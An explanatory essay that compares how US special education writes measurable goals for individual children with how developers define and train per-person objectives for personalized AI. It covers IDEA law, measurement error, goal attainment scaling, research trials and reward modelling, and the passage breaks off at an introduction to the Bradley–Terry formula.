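# Writing Objectives for Personalized AI: Lessons from Individualized Education Plans

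## Education plans for one child and AI fitted to one person

An individualized education program, or IEP, is the written plan that an American public school must have for every child who receives special education. It records what the child can do now, sets goals for the coming year and commits the school to particular services. In the 2022–23 school year, about 7.5 million children, some 15 percent of public school students, received special education under federal law, according to *The Special Education Bargain* (Hsin, 2025). Schools have written individual goals on this scale for half a century, subject to court review.

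AI developers have recently taken up a similar task. They want one system to behave differently for each user, so they need to state what the system should achieve for that person. Special education has a long record of such statements, some of which helped the child and some of which were only paperwork.

### The law and its promise

Congress offered states grants for educating children with disabilities, first in 1966 and again in 1970, but set no specific guidelines for spending them. In Pennsylvania, an association acting for children with intellectual disabilities then challenged a state law that kept them out of school. The case ended in a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, that barred the state from denying those children a free public program of education. In *Mills v. Board of Education* (1972), a court in the District of Columbia ruled that the schools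 could not exclude an eligible child from regular classes without an adequate alternative, a prior hearing and periodic review of the child's progress. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded in *Board of Education v. Rowley* (1982) that the principles of these two cases had largely guided the drafters of the statute that followed.

That statute, the Education for All Handicapped Children Act, dates from November 29, 1975. Congress had found that of roughly eight million children with disabilities, schools shut out one million entirely and gave more than half an inappropriate education. In 1990 Congress renamed it the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA). Under the law's central bargain, a state takes federal money in exchange for promising every eligible child a "free appropriate public education" (FAPE).

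President Gerald Ford signed the bill with misgivings. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2025), he wrote that everyone could agree with its aim, but that the key question was "whether the bill will really accomplish that objective." In 2004, Congress found that the law had given children access to school and improved their results, but that "low expectations" and too little use of proven teaching methods had held it back. Those findings, which now open the U.S. Code's *Education of Individuals with Disabilities*, also called for relieving teachers of paperwork that did not help children.

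The definition of FAPE, in the U.S. Code's *20 USC 1401*, has four conditions. The education must be free and under public supervision, meet the state's standards, include appropriate schooling at the preschool, elementary or secondary level, and conform to the child's IEP. None of the four fixes how much a child should learn, and the last one points back to the plan. To a large extent, then, an education is appropriate when it matches a document that the school and the parents wrote together. Hsin argues that Congress arranged this on purpose. Distrust of institutions ran deep in the 1970s, and on Hsin's account Congress gave up on defining an appropriate education, looked for a device that would hold schools to account, and left the details to whatever parents and schools could agree on at the table. (The Supreme Court has since read a minimum of educational benefit into the statute.)

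In June 2026 the Trump administration was moving responsibility for special education from the Education Department to the Department of Health and Human Services, according to ABC News' *Trump ramps up Education Department's dismantling with changes on special education* (2026). Kelly Rogers, the acting official in charge, told worried advocates in July that the health department "is not taking over IDEA", according to a recording cited in NPR's *In private call, Education Dept. tried, but failed, to reassure disability advocates* (2026). Schools' duties under the statute have not changed.

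### One child's year

Owen, an invented eight-year-old, starts third grade in September. He reads so slowly that his mother asks the school to evaluate him, and she signs a consent form on September 20. The district has 60 days, unless its state has set another limit, to determine whether Owen has a disability as the law defines it and what he needs. *Evaluations, eligibility determinations, individualized education programs, and educational placements*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars the evaluators from relying on any single measure alone. So a school psychologist tests him, his teacher describes his classwork, and his mother explains what happens at home when he has to read aloud. In mid-November the professionals and his mother decide that he is eligible.

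The IEP team meets in early December. It must include Owen's parents, at least one of his regular teachers, at least one special education teacher, a district representative who knows the curriculum and the district's resources, and someone who can interpret the test results (one of the staff already in the room may do this). Either side may bring other people who know the child. The child attends "whenever appropriate"; Owen comes for the last ten minutes. The team has to consider his strengths and his parents' worries along with the test scores, and the plan it writes must contain at least the following:

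- His present levels of achievement, which serve as the baseline, the measured starting point for judging progress. Owen reads 48 words correctly in a minute from a third-grade passage, and he skips science worksheets because of the reading.
- Measurable annual goals. By next December Owen will read 85 words correctly in a minute from a third-grade passage he has not seen before.
- How the school will gauge progress, and when it will report. His special education teacher times him every Friday, and his parents get a progress report with each report card.
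- The services, with their starting date, frequency, place and duration. From January, Owen spends 40 minutes a day, four days a week, in a reading group of three.
- How far he will be apart from classmates without disabilities, and any accommodations he needs on state tests. Owen leaves the regular class for his reading group and gets extra time on the tests.

A teenager's plan must also cover work, further education and, where relevant, independent living, starting no later than the plan in effect at age 16. The 1975 version of the list required short-term objectives for every child, but the current statute requires them only for children who take alternate assessments, which are tests built on different achievement standards. Owen's plan can therefore use one yearly number without short-term objectives.

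The district needs consent from Owen's mother again before the reading group starts, because her consent to the evaluation does not cover services. If she refused, the district could not use a hearing to override her, and it would not be violating its duty to Owen.

In March Owen reads 51 words in the Friday timings, a gain of three in two months and well below the pace he needs. His parents and the district agree in writing to add a fifth weekly session, which they can do without calling the whole team together. The plan must be in effect again when fourth grade begins, and by December, a year after the first meeting, the team has to review it and respond to any lack of expected progress. Owen now reads 79 words. If his parents find the next plan too weak, they can try mediation, then a due process hearing before an independent officer, then court. The district reevaluates him at least every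 three years unless it and his parents agree that it's unnecessary.

Owen gained 31 words per minute over the year and missed his target by six. These numbers alone don't show whether he had a good year, because reading speed is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Here, they want Owen to read well enough to learn from what he reads. The science worksheets would be better evidence of that, but the goal doesn't mention them.

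### Systems that learn from people's judgments

AI training relies heavily on proxies. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. This makes it fluent but not especially useful, so developers train it further on human feedback. In the classic method, the model writes several answers to the same request and annotators, usually paid, rank them. Developers use many such rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting how people would judge them. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After enough rounds, the language model produces answers that the reward model scores highly, which are close to what the annotators liked if the reward model predicts their judgments well.

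Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators' rankings supply the "human preferences" that guide the training, though a manager or client often decides which values the annotators should favor. The people who later use the system have relatively little influence over its design.

Developers commonly pool feedback from many people, as *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes. If half the annotators like blunt criticism and half like it gentle, a reward model trained on all of them will tend toward a compromise that suits neither. In that paper's first study, 21 participants instead each built their own reward model by talking with a system about what they considered respectful behavior. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly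 argues that a "one-size-fits-all model" serves a varied public badly, and adds the more commercial reason that models fitted to individuals can raise users' satisfaction, trust and engagement. According to *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025), a model with no stated objective falls back on a generic default and gives adequate but bland results. The paper's prototype, Poppins, watches the user's screen, infers what the person is trying to do, and writes that down as an objective the user can see and change.

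The general name for such work is personalized alignment: fitting an AI system's behavior to one person's preferences, values or interests instead of an average over many people. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) puts the underlying idea of personalization in a compact form. A personalized system follows a policy

$$\pi: \mathcal{U} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the space of user preferences, $\mathcal{C}$ the space of contexts (time, place, circumstances) and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of responses the system could give. Two people in the same context can therefore get different responses. In general alignment the first term is empty, and everyone in that context gets the same treatment. The survey keeps universal values as a requirement even for personalized systems, so a person's preferences do not get the last word on everything.

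This formula takes preferences as its input, unlike the IEP, in which a child's annual goals must meet *needs* that result from the disability. The IEP team hears what the parents want, and perhaps what the child wants, but it starts from an evaluation. A user's preferences can conflict with their needs. For example, a student who wants to pass chemistry may strongly prefer, at eleven at night, to be handed the answers. In each test scenario in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a person has a genuine long-term goal and a strong present preference that works against it, and the AI's assigned purpose is to serve the long-term goal.

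A better score does not remove the difficulty. *EduAlign* (2025), a project on language models for education, includes a rubric that grades from 0 to 5 how well an answer fits the user. An answer earns a 5 if it is closely tailored to the person's profile and goals, with suitable difficulty and steps the person can carry out. It gets a 0 if it contradicts the profile, relies on stereotypes, or gives risky advice because of poor fit. The rubric is sensible, and it penalizes inventing facts about the learner, but it grades the answer rather than what the student learns. A student could receive many 5s and learn very little. The score is therefore a proxy, like Owen's words per minute, and arguably a more distant one, since the Friday timing at least measures Owen's own performance.

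### Setting the two side by side

So far, the two fields meet mostly when teachers use AI to help write IEPs. Blad (2025), in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*, reported that a growing number of special education teachers draft all or part of their plans with AI, often in districts with no policy on it. Some evidence suggests that it helps with drafting. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) cites a 2024 trial by Rakap, who randomly assigned 22 novice teachers to work with or without ChatGPT. Those who had it wrote goals faster, and raters judged their goals better. The trial was small, and better ratings don't show that children learned more.

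Educators have also compared IEPs with "personalized learning", a loosely defined school movement that fits lessons to each student, often through software. The principal of a Chicago school that keeps a profile of every student cautioned The Hechinger Report against taking the comparison too far, saying that IEPs are rigid legal documents that schools write more for teachers, parents and lawyers than for students.

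The closest to a direct comparison with AI is *The IEP for AI Systems*, a personal essay by Salvato, a former special education teacher. Salvato once taught twelve children with twelve different IEPs in one Brooklyn classroom, and applies that experience to designing prompts and evaluation criteria by breaking compound tasks into steps, adding support and later removing it, and judging each piece of work by its own standard. This analogy treats the AI model as the child, and the designer asks what the model needs to succeed. The table below instead treats the *user* as the child. Its pairings are inferences from the two fields, and no established literature supports them.

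| Special education | Personalized AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Child | User | The plan starts from the child's needs, the AI usually from the user's preferences |
| School district | Developer | The district owes a legal duty to each child |
| Annual goal | Per-person objective: what the system should achieve for this person, in words, as a rubric or as a learned score | Parents can read the goal; a learned score may be legible to nobody |
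| Progress data | Reward or evaluation | People read progress data and then decide; a reward changes the system directly |
| Parents | Whoever speaks for the user | Often only the user |

In the third row, Owen's goal describes something he will be able to do in December, while a per-person objective more often describes the system: its tone, its level of detail, how closely its answers match a profile. The counterpart in an IEP is the list of services, which the school is supposed to change when the child isn't making progress. A developer who wanted an objective closer to an annual goal would have to say what should be different for the user and find a way to check it.

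The difference in legal duty is larger. At the start of each school year, a district must have an IEP in effect for every child with a disability in its jurisdiction, even if the child is expensive to teach or the parents are difficult. If Owen's family moves to another district in February, the new district must give him services comparable to those in his old plan until it adopts that plan or writes another. Most AI developers have no similar duty to each user. They may choose to find out what a user needs, record a baseline, and meet every year to discuss whether the product is helping, but they may also stop. Contract, privacy and consumer protection laws generally hold a company to its promises or forbid particular harms, without requiring it to do any of this.

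Suppose Owen's district buys an AI reading tutor and uses it for part of his 40 minutes. The district must still provide the education in his plan, but the vendor chose the reward used to train the tutor, and there may be nobody on the IEP team who knows what that reward is.

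## What makes a goal for one person measurable

When special educators call a goal measurable, they mean roughly that two people who watch the child separately should agree on whether he has met it. Owen's parents cannot inspect the AI tutor's reward, but they can check his reading goal. With a third-grade passage he hasn't read, a stopwatch and a pencil for marking errors, they should get about the same number as his teacher.

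### Rewriting a vague goal

Many goals fail that test, such as "Nadia will improve her communication skills." Like Owen, Nadia is an invented example. She is a ten-year-old with autism who talks easily at home and very little at school. In June her teacher might report that she has improved and her mother that she hasn't, and the goal would give them no way to settle the disagreement.

A measurable goal names a condition, an observable behavior, a criterion and a date. Nadia's team can get there in five steps:

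1. They ask what prompted the worry. When Nadia gets stuck on a math problem, she puts her head down and waits. So "improve her communication skills" becomes "ask for help".
2. They decide what counts as asking, since one observer might accept a tug on the sleeve and another might not. Nadia has to speak or type a request on her tablet, within a minute of getting stuck and with no reminder from an adult.
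3. They fix the condition: independent math work in her regular classroom. Otherwise her requests at home, where she already makes them, would count.
4. They take a baseline and set a criterion. Her special education teacher watches the next ten times Nadia gets stuck and counts two requests. The team settles on eight out of ten.
5. They add the date and the observer.

The new goal reads: "By June 5, when Nadia gets stuck during independent math work in her regular classroom, she will ask for help, aloud or on her tablet, within one minute and without a reminder, on 8 of 10 consecutive occasions. Her special education teacher will keep count."

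The new goal is longer and duller than the old one and covers much less. Nadia could meet it and still have nobody to talk to at lunch. Whoever picks the behavior in step 1 largely determines the goal's value, and the later steps can't fix a bad choice.

For a study of real IEP goals, Cox, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Intervention*, divided a goal more finely, into seven parts. Their raters gave a behavior, context or place full credit only if an outsider could reproduce it from the text alone. Some of their examples of partial and full credit:

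| Part of the goal | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | "improve emotion regulation skills" | more use of coping skills that the goal names |
| Context | "when needed" | "during transitions" |
| Place | "in class" | "in the lunch room" |
| Company | "in a group" | "with non-disabled peers" |
| Evaluator | "the teacher" | "the special education teacher" |
| Date | "in the spring" | "in 16 weeks" |
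| Criterion | "on 4 out of 5 trials", with no account of a trial | three out of four times, by teacher observation |

Teachers and clinicians often summarize this advice as SMART, though they disagree about what the letters stand for. Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation*, prefer specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-determined. Many people use "realistic" for the R, but that repeats "attainable". Their review describes two ways to measure a goal. Clinicians can ask a patient whether he has reached it, which takes his daily life into account, or they can watch him perform a task. For a patient with a temper, the review suggests a diary of outbursts, which may be more reliable than asking whether he manages his anger "75% of the time".

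A stranger who reads Nadia's goal can see that it is specific, measurable and timed, but would have to know Nadia to judge whether it is attainable or relevant.

### How far, and by when

Nadia's team chose eight out of ten by judgment. For skills that grow fairly steadily, teachers can calculate a target instead:

$$\text{goal} = \text{baseline} + (\text{weekly growth} \times \text{weeks})$$

Suppose a child reads 42 words correctly per minute in September, and the team expects her rate to rise by 1.5 words per minute each week over 30 weeks of teaching. Her goal is 42 + 1.5 × 30 = 87 words read correctly per minute.

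The arithmetic is simple, and the goal depends almost entirely on the growth rate. At one word a week the goal would be 72, and at two it would be 102. A team might use the rate at which typical classmates improve, the rate at which this child improved last year, or the rate she would need to catch up. Each reflects a different idea of what school should do for her, and the formula works with any of them. How ambitious the rate should be is a separate legal and empirical question.

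The formula also lets a team check progress during the year. Owen's goal is to go from 48 words to 85. If he has about 36 weeks of teaching, he needs to gain roughly one word a week. After two months he should have gained about eight, but in March he had gained three.

### When the score moves and the child doesn't

A difference of three words between a child's timed reading scores may not mean that his reading has changed. His score can vary because one passage is about volcanoes and another about tax, or because he slept badly. Test designers imagine timing the same child many times without his learning anything, and call the average his true score. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical distance of a single score from that average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 68 percent of scores fall within one SEM of the true score and about 95 percent within two.

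The standard error of measurement (SEM) is large for oral reading. In *Estimates of the standard error of measurement for curriculum-based measures*, Christ and Silberglitt (2007) analyzed 63,207 short reading tests that 8,200 students took over eight years. The median SEM across grades was 10 words per minute, with a range of 5 to 15. Christ and Silberglitt considered values of 5 to 9 most likely.

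Suppose that Owen's 48 and his 51 each come from one timing. Both scores contain error, so the SEM of the difference between them is larger than that of either:

$$\text{SEM}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SEM}^2 + \text{SEM}^2} \approx 1.4 \times \text{SEM}$$

Even at the favorable value of 5, this comes to about 7 words, and the 95 percent range for Owen's real gain runs from a loss of 11 to a gain of 17. He may have learned nothing since January or be well ahead of schedule. His parents and the district added a fifth weekly session based on his two scores. They may well have been right, but the two scores alone were not enough to establish that.

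Owen's teacher times him every Friday, which helps a good deal. She can draw a straight line through all the scores and read the weekly growth from its slope. If the errors in different weeks are unrelated, the standard error of that slope after $n$ weekly scores is

$$\frac{\text{SEM}}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

With an SEM of 10, the standard error of the slope is about 1.5 words a week after 8 weeks, which is more than the growth she is trying to detect. It falls to 0.6 after 15 weeks and 0.2 after 30, so she has a good estimate only when the school year is nearly over. The studies reviewed in Ardoin and Christ's *Curriculum-based measurement of oral reading* also suggested that errors were large relative to the growth expected in a week. One major cause was that passages in the same set varied in difficulty, which publishers can try to fix.

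Measurement error can also look like progress. A girl whose true score is 80, with a goal of 85 and an SEM of 10, has about a 31 percent chance of scoring 85 or more on any one Friday. If her teacher marks the goal as met the first time this happens, she has about an 84 percent chance of "meeting" it within five Fridays, even if her reading has not improved. Requiring three successes in a row would cut her chance on any given three Fridays to about 3 percent, but it would also fail many children who have reached the goal. A girl whose true score is exactly 85 would pass on three given Fridays only one time in eight.

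Schools use the same scores to choose between teaching methods. *Empirical Synthesis of the Effect of Standard Error of Measurement on Decisions* (2017) pooled 22 studies in which researchers briefly tested reading interventions on individual children to find the best one for each. A child's score under the best intervention could be within one SEM of the baseline, in which case the child may have scored higher only because the passage was easier.

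Owen's gain of 31 words over the year is probably real, since even with an SEM of 10, the 95 percent range for it starts at about 3. It is unclear whether he truly missed his target of 85, because a shortfall of six words is well within the error of one timing. A company that averages results over a million users can mostly ignore this kind of error, because it cancels out. If the company wants to know whether its product helped one user, it has to account for this error, quite possibly with fewer measurements than Owen's teacher has.

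### Five levels for each goal

Reading has a natural unit, and Nadia's requests for help can at least be counted out of ten, but the two measures cannot be averaged together. Many goals have neither a natural unit nor an obvious count. In the 1960s, the mental health researchers Kiresuk and Sherman proposed goal attainment scaling, which gives each person their own outcome measure and puts everyone's results on a common scale. Rehabilitation clinics and some special education researchers later adopted it.

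A practical guide by Turner-Stokes, *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, sets out the procedure. The patient and the team choose three or four goals. Before treatment starts, they describe five possible results for each one, with the most likely result in the middle. One of the guide's examples is a woman recovering from a stroke, whose shoulder pain wakes her at night:

| Level | Meaning | How often pain wakes her |
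|---|---|---|
| −2 | Much less than expected | Four or more times a night |
| −1 | Somewhat less than expected | Two or three times a night (her baseline) |
| 0 | Expected | Once a night |
| +1 | Somewhat more than expected | Occasionally, but not every night |
| +2 | Much more than expected | Never |

Only the number of wakings changes from level to level. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues treat changing only one variable as the most important rule for writing a scale. If one level changed how often a patient walks and the next changed whether he uses a stick, a patient who improved in only one respect would not fit any level. They also want the levels to be roughly equally spaced, with no gaps or overlaps.

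The levels also leave room for the patient and the team to disagree. A patient may want full use of a hand that the team expects to serve only as a prop. Turner-Stokes suggests writing active use at +2 and the prop at 0, so that the team records the patient's hope without promising to fulfill it.

At the end of treatment the team scores each goal and combines the scores:

$$T = 50 + \frac{10\sum w x}{\sqrt{(1-r)\sum w^2 + r\left(\sum w\right)^2}}$$

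Here $x$ is the level the person reached on a goal, from −2 to +2, $w$ is the weight of that goal, and $r$ is the expected correlation between goals, usually 0.3. The denominator looks arbitrary, but it is just the standard deviation of the weighted sum. If each goal's score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and any two goals correlate at $r$, then the variance of $\sum wx$ is

$$\sum w^2 + r\left[\left(\sum w\right)^2 - \sum w^2\right]$$

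which rearranges to the expression under the root. Dividing by the standard deviation expresses the result in standard deviations from what the team expected. Multiplying by 10 and adding 50 gives the T scale, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

Suppose a person has three goals with equal weights of 1 and results of +1, +1 and 0. The weighted sum is 2. The denominator is the square root of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9, or about 2.19, so T = 50 + 20/2.19, or about 59. This person did nearly one standard deviation better than the team expected. The choice of $r$ matters little here, since T would be about 62 if the goals were uncorrelated and about 57 if they were perfectly correlated.

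Weights also matter little, according to Turner-Stokes. A goal's weight was originally meant to be its importance multiplied by its difficulty, but weighting for difficulty sometimes biases the result, and weighted and unweighted scores are very close. The guide allows clinicians to set every weight to 1.

The choice of starting level changes the scores. The guide usually puts a patient's baseline at −1, which leaves a level below it for getting worse, while some educational researchers put it at −2. A person with three goals who makes no progress gets a T score of about 36 if the baseline is −1 and about 23 if it is −2, so readers comparing T scores between studies need to know which baseline each study used.

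### Who writes the zero

T compares what happened with what somebody predicted, and the person who makes the prediction is often the person whose work T is used to judge. Suppose the team in the example had been more cautious and written every level one step lower. The same patient with the same recovery would score +2, +2 and +1, and T would rise from 59 to 73 without anyone falsifying anything.

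Practitioners know that goal levels can be set too easy. One item on the checklist from Bard-Pondarré and colleagues has clinicians affirm that they have "honestly not defined the GAS levels so that I am sure to succeed". Turner-Stokes offers a statistical check. The mean T across many patients should be near 50, and over-cautious teams will average above it. This is useful for a clinic, but a mean of 57 could also come from treatment that worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected. The check also needs many patients, so it cannot show whether the levels for one patient were too easy.

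In research, it is safer to divide the work. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues recommend that independent staff write the scales before anyone knows which treatment a patient will get, and that other people who don't know the treatment score them. Few researchers seem to do this. A review they cite, by Harpster and colleagues, gave the scales in trials of children's rehabilitation an average quality score of 4.7 out of 17. Only a fifth of the trials reported training anyone to use the method. Trials with careful randomization and blinding did no better on this than less careful ones, which suggests that researchers treated the scales as a finished instrument when they were writing a new one for every patient.

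A fair scale can still produce a score that doesn't reflect what happened. The stroke patient also wanted to drive. She passed her driving assessment, but her adapted car hadn't arrived when she left the hospital, so the team scored the goal at −1. In another example, a patient's scale measures progress toward walking to the bakery, but the patient now bakes bread at home. Levels fixed in advance are hard to change afterwards, and a team can't anticipate everything a person might reasonably do instead.

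There is some evidence that the scores track real change. In Ruble's *Comparative Study of Idiographic vs Nomothetic Outcome Measures for Students with ASD*, autistic students' goal attainment scores were associated with parent and teacher ratings, including a standard measure of everyday skills. Turner-Stokes compares goal attainment scaling to measuring with a piece of elastic, and recommends using it beside standardized measures. This seems right for AI as well, because a developer who writes the levels for a user, builds the product and scores the result could set easy levels or score generously.

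### What schools actually write

Teachers have been trained for decades to write measurable goals, with mixed results. In *Examining the Quality of IEPs for Young Children with Autism* (2010), Ruble and colleagues rated the plans of 35 autistic children from 35 classrooms, three objectives from each. The plans described the children's present levels fairly clearly. But only 41 percent of the objectives adequately described the behavior, 39 percent adequately described the conditions, and 2 percent adequately explained how to measure progress. No objective had its own clear criterion and timeline, though that figure is a little unfair because most of the forms had no space for a date other than the annual one.

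The larger, more recent study by Cox and colleagues is somewhat more encouraging. It covers 530 social, emotional and behavioral goals for 153 autistic students at 28 schools in one Midwestern state. Raters judged the target behavior complete in 49.6 percent of the goals and partial in 50.2 percent, which leaves one goal with no recognizable behavior. The scales and samples differ too much from those of the 2010 study to show a trend, but half of these goals still required the reader to know what the writer had in mind.

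Time and habit partly explain why goals are vague. According to *Writing SMART rehabilitation goals and achieving goal attainment scaling* (2009), setting goals "can take much time and still be vague". Liu (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes*, reports that novice speech therapists often use banks of ready-made goals, many of which are vague and not tailored to any particular child. Turner-Stokes's unit keeps a menu of common goals to save time, but staff adapt the wording and encourage patients to add their own.

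### Do better goals help the child?

The best evidence comes from COMPASS, the Collaborative Model for Promoting Competence and Success, which Ruble and colleagues developed for autistic students. A consultant meets a child's parent and teacher for up to three hours. Together they choose three goals and write a teaching plan for each. The consultant then coaches the teacher, usually in four sessions over the school year, and they score the child's progress on a five-level scale.

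Several randomized trials have favored COMPASS. *A randomized controlled trial of COMPASS web-based and face-to-face teacher coaching* divided 49 pairs of teachers and children among a placebo group, COMPASS with in-person coaching and COMPASS with online coaching. Children in both COMPASS groups made more progress on their goals than those in the placebo group. *Randomized Control Trial of COMPASS for Improving Transition Outcomes of Students*, with 20 students close to leaving school, found a standardized effect of 2.1, meaning that the average COMPASS student finished about two standard deviations above the average student in the placebo group. Effects that large are very rare in education, and this one is probably due partly to the measure covering only the three things that everyone spent the year working on.

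The first trial by a team other than COMPASS's developers took place in Australia in 2021, at three schools for autistic students. *Adaptation of COMPASS for use in Autism-Specific Schools in Australia* followed 36 students. The researchers randomly assigned the schools' consultants to COMPASS or the usual planning process. The two groups did not differ significantly halfway through the year, when the students were learning at home because of the pandemic. By the end of the year, 75 percent of students in the COMPASS group had met their goal, compared with 50 percent in the comparison group.

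That gap is large, but the data behind it are shaky. Thirteen students, all in the comparison group, lacked complete scores. Comparison teachers didn't normally write five-level scales, so a researcher wrote them afterwards from each child's existing plan. A rater who didn't know the group assignments then judged the COMPASS goals to be better in difficulty, measurability and spacing. Some of the difference in attainment may therefore come from the scales. The researcher who gave the final scores didn't know the group assignments either, which removes one source of bias but doesn't correct for the difference in scales.

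The trial also cannot separate the effect of good goals from the effect of good coaching. COMPASS families and teachers had up to three hours of planning and four 90-minute coaching sessions, while the comparison group had two half-hour meetings. *Adaptation of COMPASS for use in Autism-Specific Schools in Australia* also cites an American study by Ogle and colleagues (2023) that varied the amount of coaching. Students improved significantly when their teachers had two or four sessions, but not when they had one or none, so a good goal may achieve very little if the teacher gets little or no coaching.

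Ruble and McGrew (2013) come closer to isolating the effect of the goals. *Teacher and Child Predictors of Achieving IEP Goals of Children with Autism* examines why some children did better than others among 47 teachers and children who had all received COMPASS. When compared with the child's engagement and the teacher's exhaustion, the quality of the IEP accounted for a quarter of the variation in goal attainment, which is a lot for a document. *Mechanisms of Change in COMPASS Consultation for Students With Autism* also points to IEP quality as one route by which the program works. But this is a correlation. Conscientious teachers may both write better plans and teach better, and a clear goal is easier to recognize as met.

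Together, the trials make it likely that measurable goals help when someone keeps returning to them during the year. They don't show that a school could get the same benefit by improving only the wording, which is the easiest part to automate.

### What a form can check

A Taiwanese system automates exactly that part. Its developers, Kuanlin Chen and Cheng-En Ou, describe in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* how a small language model reads the transcript of a conversation between a parent and a teacher and drafts goals from it. It runs on one consumer graphics card, so the transcript can stay inside the school. The draft has to fit a schema, a fixed form with rules that a program can test:

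- Each of the parent's concerns comes with a quotation and belongs to one of six areas of development. Exactly one concern is the primary one.
- Each goal describes something the child will do. It may not begin with words like "do not" or "avoid".
- The standard for mastery contains a quantity: a count, a number of minutes or a percentage.
- Each annual goal has two or three semester goals beneath it.

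These rules catch real mistakes. In a test on ten interviews, Llama-4-Maverick, one of the larger models Chen and Ou used for comparison, once marked several concerns as primary, and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview once wrote too few semester goals.

Chen and Ou also tried to prevent schema errors by having their system block, word fragment by word fragment, any text that would cause one. On 55 further interviews, their trained model produced valid forms for all 55 without the block and for 51 with it. In the other four cases, the constrained text continued until it hit the length limit. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, and later runs pointed to problems in the training setup.

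The quality of the goals is a separate matter that nobody has measured yet. The trained model's drafts resembled those of two special education teachers more closely than the larger models' drafts did, but similarity to an expert's wording is weak evidence that a goal is good. The teachers had also started from another AI model's drafts and left 64 percent of the fields unchanged, and all the interviews were synthetic.

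The goal "Nadia will show growing confidence in 80 percent of group activities" is positive, includes a percentage and fits under social and emotional development, but no two observers would count "growing confidence" the same way. A program that only checked whether a goal named some behavior would have accepted 529 of the 530 real goals that Cox and colleagues rated, including the half that were too vague for an outsider to use. These ratings suggest that schools describe the behavior too vaguely far more often than they leave it out, so such a program would miss the more common problem.

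A developer could ask a second language model to judge whether each behavior is observable. This might work well, though it replaces a rule with a judgment that somebody has to test. Neither a program nor a person can tell from reading Nadia's goal whether she asked for help twice in ten tries, or whether asking for help in math was the right thing to work on. The quotation rule has the same limit. Training raised the share of exact quotations from 25 to 81 percent under the same constraints, but an exact quotation proves only that the parent said those words, and the parent may have been more worried about something else.

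### An objective for an AI writing coach

The same parts can serve an adult who uses AI. Marta, who is also invented, inspects rental housing for a city and has to write a report after each visit. She finds the writing miserable. She subscribes to an AI writing coach that comments on her drafts and will rewrite them if she asks. She tells it she wants to learn to write the reports herself.

"Help Marta become a better writer" has the same flaw as Nadia's first goal. "Give Marta feedback that she rates as helpful" is easy to measure, but it describes the coach. To get an objective about Marta, someone has to find out what she can do now. In January she writes three reports without AI, each in an hour and from another inspector's notes. A colleague scores them against the department's ten-item checklist, which covers such things as whether the report cites evidence for each violation and gives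 the landlord a deadline. Her median score is 4. The objective can then be:

> By June 30, given one hour, no AI assistance and another inspector's notes that she has not seen before, Marta will write a report that meets at least 8 of the 10 items on her department's checklist. She will do this on three reports in a row, scored by a colleague who does not know when she wrote them.

The words "no AI assistance" matter most, because without them Marta could meet the objective in the first week by handing in the coach's rewrites. Using notes she hasn't seen keeps her from memorizing a good report, and requiring three reports makes it less likely that she passes only because one set of notes was easy. The colleague scores the January and June reports in one shuffled pile so that a wish to see improvement can't raise the June scores.

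The target of eight is a guess, because there is no table of normal weekly growth for housing inspectors to give the formula a rate. Marta and whoever helps her set the target could easily choose one that is too low. The checklist may also be a poor guide if landlords ignore tidy reports as readily as messy ones.

Checking this objective takes three hours of Marta's time, which she spends writing without the coach she pays for, and an afternoon of her colleague's. Using the coach's logs would take no extra time, but they contain only drafts she wrote with its help, and those could improve every week while her unaided reports stayed at four out of ten.

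## What personalized AI is trained to satisfy

The company behind Marta's writing coach would struggle to train it on her June objective, which produces one result per user every six months. Reactions to the coach's answers are much easier to collect, because every evening users pick one rewrite over another, keep a sentence or leave a star rating. Most current methods of fitting a model to one person build their objective from these reactions.

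### Notes about the user

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and gives it text about the user before it answers. The text might be instructions the user typed, a memory of earlier conversations or a profile drawn from a questionnaire. If Marta types "I want to learn to write these reports myself," she has written a per-person objective in plain words, but nobody scores the coach against it. How closely the coach follows it depends on how well it learned to follow instructions in its general training.

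*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this method at Google DeepMind. Over five days, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot read summaries of their earlier conversations, another's read a profile based on a long survey, and a third group's had no personal information. Both personalized groups rated their chatbot as more personal than the third group did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but they felt no closer to it and found it no more useful or competent. All three groups warmed to their chatbots at about the same rate.

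After the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know users too soon may feel intrusive, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the memory group's chatbot had no memories on the first day. It had only instructions on how to personalize, and those alone may have made its manner worse.

A profile can also have a training objective of its own. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to write a short summary of a person's preferences and a second to answer using that summary. The first model gets more reward when its summary helps the second distinguish the answers the person chose from the ones she rejected. Across four benchmarks, this generally improved personalization and cut the added text by up to a factor of ten. The summaries grew shorter during training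 even though nothing penalized length, probably because details that don't help predict choices add no reward. Marta's wish to learn would therefore stay in her summary only if it helped predict which answers she picks.

### Learning from pairs of answers

A reward model usually learns from pairs. A user sees two answers to the same request and picks one, and the developer fits rewards to many such picks with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

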